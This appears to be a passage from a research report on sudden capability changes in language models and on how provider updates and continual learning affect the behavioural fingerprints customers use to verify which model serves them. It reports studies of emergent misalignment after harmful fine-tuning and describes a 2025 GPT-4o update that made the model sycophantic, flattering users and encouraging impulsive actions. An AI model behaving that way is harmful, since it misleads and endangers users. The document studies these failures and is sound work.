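Researchers have made some progress in predicting sudden capability changes. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that models reliably acquire combined skills after the component skills, so at least the order is predictable. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) predicted the timing in 30 small models with identical configurations. The moment when one type of attention head formed predicted when each model would learn to continue repeated patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical warning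 of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. However, in an artificial language that Howe designed as a trap, this signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, while a combination of signals gave none. Such forecasts require access to a model's internals during training, which customers don't have.

### Phases that every model passes through

Studies of emergence pick out particular tasks, so they can't show whether a model's behaviour as a whole changes abruptly. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined ordinary word prediction in 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, covering three network designs and two sets of training text. It tested how far three simple quantities could account for the probabilities each checkpoint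 gave to words: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to the rest of the context.

All the models went through the same three phases in the same order, though the timing differed between models. At first their predictions followed the frequency of individual words. They then depended more on sequences of words, and finally the changes slowed and began to level off. Frequency, sequence and meaning together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at the peak of the first phase, and at least half of it at all but the earliest checkpoints.

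Different seeds gave almost identical results, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a split between success and failure. Both findings can hold because two training runs can agree closely on everyday text and still differ completely in whether they have learned a specific skill. The regular phases therefore don't guarantee that particular abilities will appear on schedule, and they aren't evidence of sudden success at a task.

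Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found three phases inside the models as well. For each piece of text, a model computes a long list of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. Li and colleagues measured how many independent directions these lists vary in. In the OLMo and Pythia models, the number of directions collapsed early in training, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank again. The overall prediction error fell almost steadily, without showing these reversals.

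Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose throughout the expansion and the contraction, while accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself, rose suddenly, with most of the gain during the contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends more on combining information across a long context. The timing is consistent with this but does not prove that the contraction caused the rise.

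After this first stage of training, fine-tuning on example answers or on human preferences expanded the representations again, while reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, contracted them and made the answers less varied. A developer who applies another round of such training to an existing model can therefore change how varied its answers are as well as its abilities.

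### A transition during fine-tuning

Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, measured how quickly fine-tuning can change a finished model. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 397 steps on medical questions with dangerous but plausible answers, and asked it general questions, such as what it would wish for. By the end of the fine-tuning, a judge model classed 26% of its answers to eight such questions as misaligned, and 35% of its answers to a longer list of 100.

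To find when the change happened, they sampled 500 answers to each of the eight questions at every second training step. They compared the answers before and after each point with a measure that runs from 0, when the two groups are indistinguishable, to 1, when the best possible classifier can always tell them apart. The training gradient, which indicates how strongly the examples are changing the weights, peaked at step 59, giving an early warning of the change in behaviour. The answers as a whole changed fastest around step 83, and their alignment around step 97. The order of these last two peaks is less certain, because each comparison averaged over about 20 steps on either side.

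Alignment accounted for only 3% of the total change in the answers. The answers also changed in length, formatting, confidence and other aspects of style, and the model became more likely to take a side on political and ethical questions. Anyone who monitored only the rate of harmful answers would have missed most of these changes.

These figures come from a single training run that modified a small part of one of the model's 48 layers. Arnold and Lörch report that when they trained all the weights instead, the largest change seemed to come in the first step. The training method, as well as the examples, therefore affects when a transition comes and how sudden it looks.

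### How a deployed model can jump

All of these transitions happen while training changes the weights. A snapshot's weights are fixed, so it cannot grok or undergo any other training transition, however many questions it answers. Customers see only the snapshots that the provider chooses to serve, so a gradual improvement can look like a jump if the provider replaces one snapshot with another after months of further training.

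A sudden jump can also look gradual. Suppose an old snapshot completes a task 11% of the time and a new one 60%. If the provider first sends a tenth of requests to the new snapshot, the measured success rate will be about 16%. When half the requests go there, it will be about 35%. Someone who measures only this average might conclude that one model is slowly improving.

A model's success rate can change even when its weights do not, because it also depends on what the model receives and what it is allowed to do. Wei and colleagues describe how large models solved more mathematical word problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. This helped only models trained with more than roughly 10²³ operations. A user of such a model can therefore discover a jump in performance by changing the prompt.

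A user of an endpoint can meet a sudden capability change in four main ways:

| Case | What changes | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| New weights under an old name | The provider serves a different snapshot | Different answers to the same prompts, with or without an announcement |
| A larger reasoning budget | The model may write more intermediate working before it answers | Longer waits, possibly a larger bill, and better results on long problems |
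| New tools | The model can use a search engine, a calculator or other software | Links, recent facts or exact calculations, and sometimes a record of the tools used |
| Learning after release | Further training updates the weights repeatedly | Answers that change gradually or in steps, and perhaps differently for different customers |

None of the studies above measured such a jump at a commercial endpoint, so they don't show how often each case occurs. The ten-step example shows that large jumps are possible without new weights. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the whole task 11% of the time. If a larger budget lets it check every step and retry once after detecting a mistake, it gets each step right 96% of the time and completes the whole task 66% of the time. This assumes that the model detects every mistake and that a second attempt is as likely to succeed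 as the first. Real gains would probably be smaller, since a model may well repeat its mistake.

Tools work differently because they improve only the steps they can perform. If three of the ten steps are calculations and a calculator always gets them right, success on the whole task rises from 11% to 21%. The effect can be far greater when a step was impossible before, and the sharp threshold is then real, although it lies in the surrounding software. A model without a search engine can't look up yesterday's election result, but the same model may answer correctly as soon as it has one, with no change to its weights.

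When a provider releases new weights under an existing model name, any of the model's behaviour can change, including abilities the provider did not intend to change. The experiments with random seeds suggest that a model retrained at the same size on the same data could gain or lose a skill by chance. Nobody knows how common this is in the largest models, because training them many times would be too expensive.

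Customers could encounter a training transition while using an endpoint only if the model keeps learning after release. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) shows what this might look like. It applied reinforcement learning to models that had already completed their main training, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Nemotron-14B. On programming problems, the models made almost no progress for a long time, then improved abruptly and levelled off. In one case, further training eventually made performance collapse. If a provider kept serving the latest weights during such a run, customers would see a long period of apparent stability, then a sudden gain and possibly a sudden loss. If it served only checkpoints that had passed its own tests, they would see a few separate versions instead.

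## What a sudden capability change does to a stored fingerprint

When a provider replaces a snapshot with a much more capable one, a customer who enrolled the old snapshot still holds its fingerprint. A fingerprint identifies a model only as long as the model's typical answers, and the spread of those answers, stay roughly as they were at enrolment. A sudden capability change alters both, which suggests that the stored fingerprint no longer identifies the model.

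Any test that compares new answers with old ones requires the model to be stable. It is less certain that a capability change alters both the answers and their spread. Such a change affects only the prompts that call on the new ability or that the same retraining happened to influence, and the spread may stay the same even when the answers change. For example, results on a pass-or-fail task have a variance of p(1−p), where p is the success rate, so a model that jumps from 5% to 95% has a variance of 0.0475 both before and after.

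After a sudden capability change, a stored fingerprint is still an accurate record of the old snapshot. A test that reports a difference after an upgrade is correct, because the old snapshot is gone. But the customer can no longer use the fingerprint to confirm that the new answers come from the old model's legitimate successor. The test may report a difference without showing its cause, the probes may miss the change altogether, or they may stop distinguishing the model from its rivals.

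### An alarm that does not reveal the cause

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 of 100 attempts at enrolment, and the same endpoint solves it in 90 of 100 a month later. The standard error of the reference is √(0.05 × 0.95/100), or about 0.022, so the increase of 0.85 is about 39 standard errors. The standardised difference, which also includes the sampling noise in the new answers, is about 23, and allowing for serving noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 lowers it to about 14. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the increase on any of these figures.

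But an improved snapshot and another company's model could both score 90%. If that result is equally likely under both explanations, then by Bayes' rule it doesn't change their relative odds. A customer who thought an upgrade was four times as likely as a substitution should still think so after seeing the result, whether the difference is 3 standard errors or 39. More samples would make the customer more certain that something changed, but wouldn't help distinguish an upgrade from a substitution.

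A large improvement makes it less likely that a reseller has substituted a model to save money, because the substitute would usually be cheaper and perform worse. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning in evaluating a test for resellers' endpoints. Its 16 models allow 240 pairings of a claimed model with a different one. It counts only the 155 in which the substitute was in the same price tier as the claimed model or a cheaper one, and the test detected them all. The test also detected most of the other 85, but the published error rates exclude these pairings and therefore leave out many of the substitutions that would look most like a sudden improvement. Price is also an imperfect guide to capability, since a new cheap model can outperform an old expensive one.

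Fang and colleagues audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven. On one platform, 47.9% of the answers from an endpoint sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the reference, compared with 4.3% when the reference endpoint was compared with itself. They still describe the result as a statistical inconsistency and say that finding the cause requires independent evidence. Bruckner says the same about the anomalies in his survey, and includes updated weights among the innocent explanations.

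A match with another model on file would be more informative. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, lay 0.141 from one of Alibaba's Qwen models, about the median distance between two halves of a single model's answers. A customer whose endpoint suddenly matched a competitor's model this closely would have good evidence of a substitution. But a newly released successor, or a substitute whose fingerprint nobody has recorded, would match nothing on file.

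### Changes that the probes miss

A capability change can also leave a fingerprint almost unchanged. For example, a fingerprint might have 40 probes, like Bruckner's, each contributing a distance of 0.14 when nothing has changed. If a new snapshot answers one probe so differently that its distance rises to 1, the maximum, and the other 39 stay the same, the average rises only to about 0.16. In Bruckner's data, changing only the provider typically produced a distance of 0.227, and about four of the 40 probes would have to change completely to reach that. A tester who looks only at the average could therefore miss a complete change in one kind of answer.

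This example probably exaggerates the danger when the provider has retrained the model, because retraining rarely changes only one kind of answer. Arnold and Lörch's medical fine-tuning also altered the style of answers to general questions, and a test that uses token probabilities can detect a single training step. A sensitive enough test may therefore detect a retrained model even if none of its probes involves the new ability. But it detects only the retraining, so a trivial update could produce the same alarm as a large gain in ability.

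New tools and larger reasoning budgets are harder to detect, because they can improve results on long tasks without changing the weights or the answers to short questions. Bruckner's one-word probes, which he runs with reasoning switched off, would miss such an improvement. In the earlier ten-step example, a larger reasoning budget raised success from 11% to 66%, but a customer checking the endpoint with these probes would see only the usual noise.

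KBF's robustness shows the same limitation. Fang and colleagues tried it on five models under six configurations, which varied the temperature, gave the model a role such as customer support and, in two cases, added retrieved documents. In 30 trials with the correct model, the test never raised an alarm. This is useful to an auditor of resellers, since an honest reseller may well add such features. But the test would not tell a customer whether the endpoint had gained access to a document store.

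Fingerprints that respond to configuration might do better. Software usually describes the available tools to a model in text before the user's prompt. FLIPS, the test based on random binary sequences, can often tell one system prompt from another, so it might detect a new tool from the added instructions even if the model never used the tool during the check. Richardeau and colleagues did not test this. A more direct approach is to include a few long tasks that a model can complete only with extra reasoning or a particular tool, but these tasks cost more to run and their results vary more.

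### Probes that stop telling models apart

Probes can also stop distinguishing models when several of them learn to answer correctly. Suppose model A solves a problem 50% of the time and model B solves it 80% of the time. With 100 answers from each, the difference of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.064, so the models are 4.7 standard errors apart and easy to distinguish. Later versions of A and B succeed 99% and 98% of the time. The difference is now 0.01 with a standard error of about 0.017, or 0.6 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance.

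To separate the new versions as clearly as the old ones, the tester would need about 6,500 answers from each instead of 100. The difference between the models has shrunk to a thirtieth of what it was, while the standard error of that difference has fallen only to about a quarter. The standard error fell because each model's answers have become more consistent, with the variance of a single result from A dropping from 0.25 to 0.0099.

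KBF ("knowledge boundary as fingerprint") depends heavily on the difficulty of its questions. The tester asks the reference model to propose obscure numerical facts, then asks it about each one again under varied prompts and settings. Only questions that get the same answer every time become probes, even if that answer is wrong. The tester then asks the reference these questions once more and calculates an upper limit on how often it disagrees with its earlier answers. An endpoint fails the audit if it disagrees with the stored answers significantly more often than this limit.

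Fang and colleagues compared these boundary questions with easier and harder ones, using four models in turn as the reference:

| Type of question | Reference repeats its recorded answer | Other models give that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | Consistently | 78–96% of the time |
| Facts at the boundary of its knowledge | 84–93% of the time | 44–79% of the time |
| Facts too obscure for it | 39–45% of the time | Varies between models |

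Only the boundary questions combine a repeatable reference with clear differences between models, but the boundary moves when a model learns more. If a new snapshot correctly answers questions that its predecessor got wrong, it will disagree with many of the stored answers and trigger an alarm. If the tester then records a new reference using the old questions, the reference will distinguish models less well, because most of the answers will be correct and any other capable model will give them too. *Stemma* relies on questions that a model gets wrong, so it would lose its evidence in the same way. Fang and colleagues avoid this by generating new questions for each version of a model.

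A capability jump can create useful probes as well as destroy them. A problem that all the models failed becomes informative when one of them starts to solve it. Requests for a favourite number or a random city have no correct answer for better models to converge on, so greater ability alone should not make all models' answers the same. Heavy post-training can still change these answers, as it may have done with Nemotron.

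### Fingerprints that survive retraining

A customer who gets an unexplained alarm could run a second test to check whether the new model was derived from the old one. If it was, an upgrade is the more likely explanation; otherwise, the provider has probably replaced the model. Researchers have tested how well fingerprints that identify derived models survive modification, mainly to help owners find copies of their models. The most durable of these fingerprints require access to a model's internals.

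Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, fingerprint a model by how it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They feed it about 5,000 prompts of each kind and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token of every prompt. For each layer, they subtract the average state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. They scale these differences to the same length and average them over the middle 90% of the layers to get the refusal vector, a direction in the model's internal space. They compare two models by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones.

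Quantised copies had similarity scores of at least 0.97 against their originals, fine-tuned versions between 0.68 and 0.93, and models merged with others between 0.67 and 0.79. Independently trained models all scored within about 0.03 of zero. This gap allowed Xu and Sheng to assign all 76 derivatives in one test to the correct family out of six. Two models whose safety training other people had tried to undo scored 0.47 and 0.50. They argue that the drop is a forensic sign of tampering, while the remaining similarity still identifies the family.

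The evidence supports the claim about families better than the claim about tampering. A version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model scored 0.53 to 0.63 against four other Llama derivatives, and one from which a company had removed many weights scored about 0.3. Neither modification was an attack on safety, so a score of 0.5 does not show what happened to a model. The two tampered models derive from Llama 3, but the listed originals include only Llama 3.1, so the version difference may explain part of the drop. The DeepSeek model is the most relevant case here because its extra training was meant to improve reasoning. Its vector still somewhat resembled those of its relatives, but less than most ordinary fine-tunes did.

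*AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, applying seven fingerprints to models derived from Meta's Llama-2-7B. HuRef compares the models' weights, while REEF compares their internal responses to the same inputs. The paper's own method, also called AttnDiff, changes one word in a sentence to reverse its meaning, as in "parallel lines always intersect", and measures how the model's attention shifts. ProFLingo and LLMmap need only the text of the answers. ProFLingo searches for unusual prompts that make a model and its descendants give a chosen response. The table shows similarity to the original model after three amounts of further training.

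| Fingerprint | Access needed | Vicuna, chat (370 million tokens) | CodeLLaMA, programming (500 billion) | Llemma, mathematics (700 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Weights | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| REEF | Internal states | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| AttnDiff | Internal states | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LLMmap | Text | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ProFLingo | Text | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The HuRef scores explain why studies appear to conflict over how far further training moves a model's weights. According to *modelDNA* (2026), the HuRef paper established that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback barely change the direction of the weights. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) likewise found that attention-weight statistics stayed remarkably consistent in two Qwen models that others had fine-tuned for reasoning. These findings fit the Vicuna column, but programming and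 mathematics training on a thousand times as much text moved the weights much further. The amount of training therefore seems to matter more to a weight-based fingerprint than the resulting ability, and a modest fine-tune could greatly improve reasoning while leaving such a fingerprint intact.

The scores in different rows are on different scales, and a high score means little if unrelated models also score highly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore tested how well each method separated 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B from 33 unrelated models. The AUC was 0.99 for AttnDiff and REEF, 0.89 for LLMmap and 0.84 for ProFLingo. LLMmap's high scores on CodeLLaMA and Llemma are therefore weaker evidence of shared origin than they appear.

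Recognising a model's family is also easier than recognising its direct parent. In *Beyond QA Matching*, Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026) assembled 34 models, including 22 whose direct parent is publicly documented. They tested how often each method ranked the true parent first in a list that included siblings and more distant relatives. LLMmap did so in 23% of cases, REEF in 68%, and Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of two models' answers, in 64%. Their own method, BReF, did so in all 22 cases.

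BReF makes 13 small edits to each of 971 multiple-choice questions and records how each edit changes a model's probabilities for the four options. For each pair of models, it selects the 25 questions to which both respond most strongly and compares the directions of the changes. When Zeng and colleagues used all 971 questions instead, the method still separated different families almost perfectly (AUC 0.9995) but found only 19 of the 22 parents. A method can therefore separate families well and still make mistakes between close relatives, such as an upgraded model and its predecessor, or perhaps a flagship model and the cheaper sibling that a dishonest provider would substitute for it.

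BReF does not need the weights, but it needs the probabilities of all four options, which few public endpoints return. A customer who receives only text cannot use most of the better methods in these benchmarks. Signals that owners embed on purpose are not a dependable alternative. Xu and Sheng compared methods across 48 modified models, and two that use embedded signals and work through ordinary queries succeeded 52% and 58% of the time.

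### Tests across a real capability change

No published study appears to have stored a black-box fingerprint and then checked whether it still identified the model after a sudden capability change. Existing benchmarks include different kinds of modifications but don't measure how much each one changed the model's abilities. LeaFBench, the main benchmark in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), contains 149 model instances built on seven foundation models. It covers fine-tuning, merging, distillation, system prompts and retrieval, and scores methods on how well they separate derivatives from unrelated models. Liu and colleagues observe in their survey that existing methods often fail after routine adaptation, and call for shared benchmarks with fixed sets of modifications.

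The 36 derivatives in the AttnDiff study included models trained on human preferences, some of them by reinforcement learning. At a low threshold, AttnDiff identified all 36 as derivatives, but it also wrongly accepted 8 of the 33 unrelated models. Preference training mainly changes a model's manner and willingness to answer, so this result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning on programming or mathematics, which produced the abrupt gains in *RL Grokking Recipe*.

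The closest test of whether a fingerprint survives the period when abilities first appear uses one that exists before training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed random text to untrained networks and found that each strongly favoured certain tokens. In a network with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one random seed made a single token the top prediction for up to 6% of the inputs, and another seed favoured a different token for up to 10%. They then trained a small model on web text. At every checkpoint they examined, its internal responses to random text were weakly correlated with those of the same network before training, and this correlation was stronger than the one with a network from another seed. Their fingerprint, SeedPrint, tests whether two models share such correlations. They report that it works throughout training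 and on fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters.

SeedPrint shows that some trace of a model's identity can survive extensive training. But it requires access to the model's internal states, and Li, Tong and colleagues did not track when particular abilities appeared. Because SeedPrint identifies common origin, it should give the same result before and after a capability jump. That would help a customer decide whether an improved model descended from the old one, but it would not reveal the jump. A capability can appear after a small amount of further training, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that tests of intermediate checkpoints offer limited assurance about the final model. For the same reason, a matching lineage does not make an old safety evaluation valid for the new version.

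Researchers could test directly whether a jump in capability changes a fingerprint, using the small models in which Baherwani and colleagues found abrupt gains between neighbouring checkpoints. They could take a text-only fingerprint at each checkpoint and compare the distance across a jump with two others: the distance between neighbouring checkpoints without a jump, and the distance between models trained from different seeds. If a jump changed the fingerprint less than a change of seed did, a reference taken before the jump could still identify the model. These small models follow instructions poorly, so the probes would have to be texts to continue instead of questions to answer. The results also might not carry over to the much larger models that customers rent.

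## How models change after release

Routine updates can also make a stored fingerprint out of date, even if the model keeps the same name and its abilities don't improve dramatically. At least one company now updates the weights of a commercial product several times a day.

### Changes under an unchanged name

In 2023 many users suspected that OpenAI's GPT-4 was getting worse. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to its March and June 2023 snapshots. GPT-4's accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the share of its programs that ran and passed their tests without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The older GPT-3.5 improved on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

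Part of GPT-4's decline came from formatting marks that the June snapshot put around its code, which stopped the programs from running. When the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, so the code itself had improved. On prime numbers, the June snapshot mostly did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* argues that the study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers. When the critics added 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot called nearly all of them prime and the June snapshot called nearly everything composite, so both seemed to be guessing. Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added composite numbers too, and the March snapshot recognised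 about 70% of them. The two results may differ because the critics excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The March snapshot could probably spot small factors but not test harder numbers.

Which side is right makes little difference to a fingerprint, because a fingerprint records behaviour. The formatting marks also mattered to customers, because they would have broken any software that ran GPT-4's code directly. The study also estimated how much answers vary by chance, by comparing two runs of the same snapshot. These disagreed on only 2.8% of answers to an opinion survey in March and 7.0% in June, whereas GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between the two months.

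A more abrupt change came in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

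The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, users could have used the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different system prompt, and the old weights again. A customer who took a fingerprint every Wednesday would have missed the change, because the old version was running on the Wednesdays before and after it. A customer who recorded a reference fingerprint on the Saturday would have had a reference for a model that was no longer available by the middle of the next week.

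Providers also change their models' behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes intermittently worse answers from Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in its serving stack. InfoQ (2025) describes all three. The first misrouted requests, and in its worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The second, a server misconfiguration, corrupted some answers from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for four days and from Sonnet 4 for nine. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between the kinds of hardware Anthropic runs Claude on, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

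A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect with a fingerprint. Suppose a model normally answers "yes" 60% of the time and every misrouted request gets a "no". In the worst hour, the share of "yes" answers would fall to about 50%. Comparing 100 answers from normal operation with 100 from that hour would give a standardised difference of only about 1.4, even ignoring serving noise. The misrouting started at 0.8% of requests (Panin, 2026, *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*), a rate that would lower the share by half a percentage point.

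In April 2026 Anthropic published an account of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to a summary by Panin, who runs an AI computing company and urges businesses to run models on their own hardware, the account named three changes, none to the model itself. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, introduced a bug that discarded earlier reasoning after a session had been idle, and added an instruction to be brief that made the code worse. Panin calls the changes intentional, though the bug probably was not. Customers have brought a class action alleging that Anthropic degraded its paid plans between 4 March and 6 May 2026.

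Most fingerprints would have missed at least two of these changes. Bruckner's one-word probes can't detect a change in reasoning effort. A test that starts a new session for each question would never trigger a bug that appears only after a pause.

Ordinary updates can also reduce accuracy. Panin cites a 2024 study by Ma, Yang and Kästner in which 58.8% of prompt-model combinations became less accurate after a provider's update. About 70% of those drops were larger than five percentage points.

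### Labels that the provider issues

OpenAI attaches a code called "system_fingerprint" to some of its answers and advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed. The code is a label that OpenAI assigns to the configuration serving a request. It is not a behavioural fingerprint, because OpenAI can produce it without measuring any answers.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) examined how stable these labels are. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 11,600 labels for each of six OpenAI model names, 69,600 in total. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from a single account, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, so any variation in the labels had to come from OpenAI.

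| Model name | Different labels | Share of the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (undated) | 223 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o (undated) | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |
| GPT-4o, 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |

Even the steadiest model with a dated name had 37 labels in two months, although developers usually treat such models as fixed versions. Two of its answers picked at random from that period would have the same label less than 19% of the time. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the labels cannot show whether a model is the one that someone evaluated earlier, and the data support this conclusion.

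The 223 labels are not evidence that GPT-4.1 behaved in 223 different ways, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what a label covers. A new label could reflect a software update or a different group of machines with no effect on the answers, and a change that matters to customers might not change the label. Ristea and Mavroudis did not compare the answers that came with the labels, so their data are not enough to support their argument that so much variation would defeat fingerprinting methods that treat a model's answers as a direct record of the model. Bruckner's comparison of providers measured answers, so it is better evidence of how far a serving stack can change a fingerprint.

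The labels did reveal which snapshot an undated name was using. The undated GPT-4o shared 121 of its 137 labels with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two dated versions, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the name pointed to the August snapshot. Customers may soon lose this clue, because OpenAI has marked the label field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface. To establish identity by other means, Ristea and Mavroudis look to behavioural fingerprints taken by outsiders and cryptographic attestation, in which the provider's hardware signs a record of what it is running.

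### Learning from use

In all these cases, the model's weights stayed fixed while customers used it, and any new weights arrived as a separate release. In continual learning, the weights keep changing in response to new data or use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains the difference with an imaginary programming assistant, CodeBot. Today a developer would train CodeBot, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, then repeat the process months later for the next version. If CodeBot learned continually, every suggestion a user accepted, rejected or corrected would help update its weights. After six months, it would no longer be the model the evaluators had tested.

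The code editor Cursor already runs a loop of this kind. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model by reinforcement learning. Cursor serves the current weights, records which suggestions users accept, turns these responses into rewards, and adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. It then has to release the new weights before continuing, because the method needs on-policy data, meaning responses to the current version of the model. Each cycle took one and a half to two hours.

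A simplified version of the reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns more by staying silent whenever p is below 25%. The model that came out of this training made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

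By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar loop for Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they could release a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from users' sessions. Before a release, Cursor runs its own tests on the new checkpoint and holds it back if performance has dropped significantly. In a trial against the earlier version, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

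Composer's weights do not change during a conversation, but each checkpoint the loop produces may last only a few hours. This undermines the precaution of recording a reference over several days. At Composer's fastest pace, three days would cover about 14 checkpoints, and the tester could not separate serving noise from changes in the weights.

Continual learning, memory and document retrieval can all make a product seem to learn, but only continual learning changes the model's weights. When ChatGPT recalls a user's name or reads an uploaded file, the software adds text to the prompt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. Stored memories and retrieved documents can still change the model's answers, so a fingerprint taken through an account with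 stored memories reflects the account as well as the model. OpenAI found that in some cases users' stored memories made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse.

Praising a chatbot doesn't change its weights during the conversation, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. But the provider may use the praise later. With GPT-4o, a separate round of training used users' ratings to update the weights.

The Oxford article, published in January 2026, said that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models and was probably still some way off. Some people in the industry expected it sooner. Transformer quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas as predicting that the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. In late 2026, providers still release the leading general-purpose models as separate named versions, and none appears to have announced that it updates the weights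 continually from use. Cursor has an advantage because its product is narrow and its users quickly accept or reject the output. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour, but they expect feedback to become less frequent as the model takes on longer tasks.

General-purpose models may not need to change their weights to learn on the job. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the argument that a model able to read enough text at once could take in six months of job experience from its prompt. Its weights would stay fixed, but its behaviour could still differ greatly between customers.

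### Forgetting

Training a network on something new can damage its existing abilities, because the same weights support both old and new ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. An update intended to improve one skill may therefore weaken others without anyone noticing, including some that a customer has tested.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time and then tested them on other tasks. They compared fine-tuning on correct answers written by a larger model with reinforcement learning on the trained model's own answers. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

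| Task in training | Fine-tuning: gain on the task | Fine-tuning: average loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on the task | Reinforcement learning: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The other tasks included two safety tests because earlier work had shown that fine-tuning often erodes safety training. But the losses are averages, so a small average loss could hide a larger change in how often a model refuses harmful requests.

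Chen, Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. Fine-tuning pulls a model towards answers that someone else wrote and that it might rarely have produced itself. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model already gives some of the time, so it disturbs the model less. Other features of the reinforcement learning algorithm mattered little. Removing a penalty for straying from the original model made almost no difference in most of the tests, and a much simpler algorithm caused about as little forgetting. Fine-tuning caused only mild forgetting when the model generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

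Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that the best single predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model. They measured this with the KL divergence, which Bruckner uses to build his distance between fingerprints.

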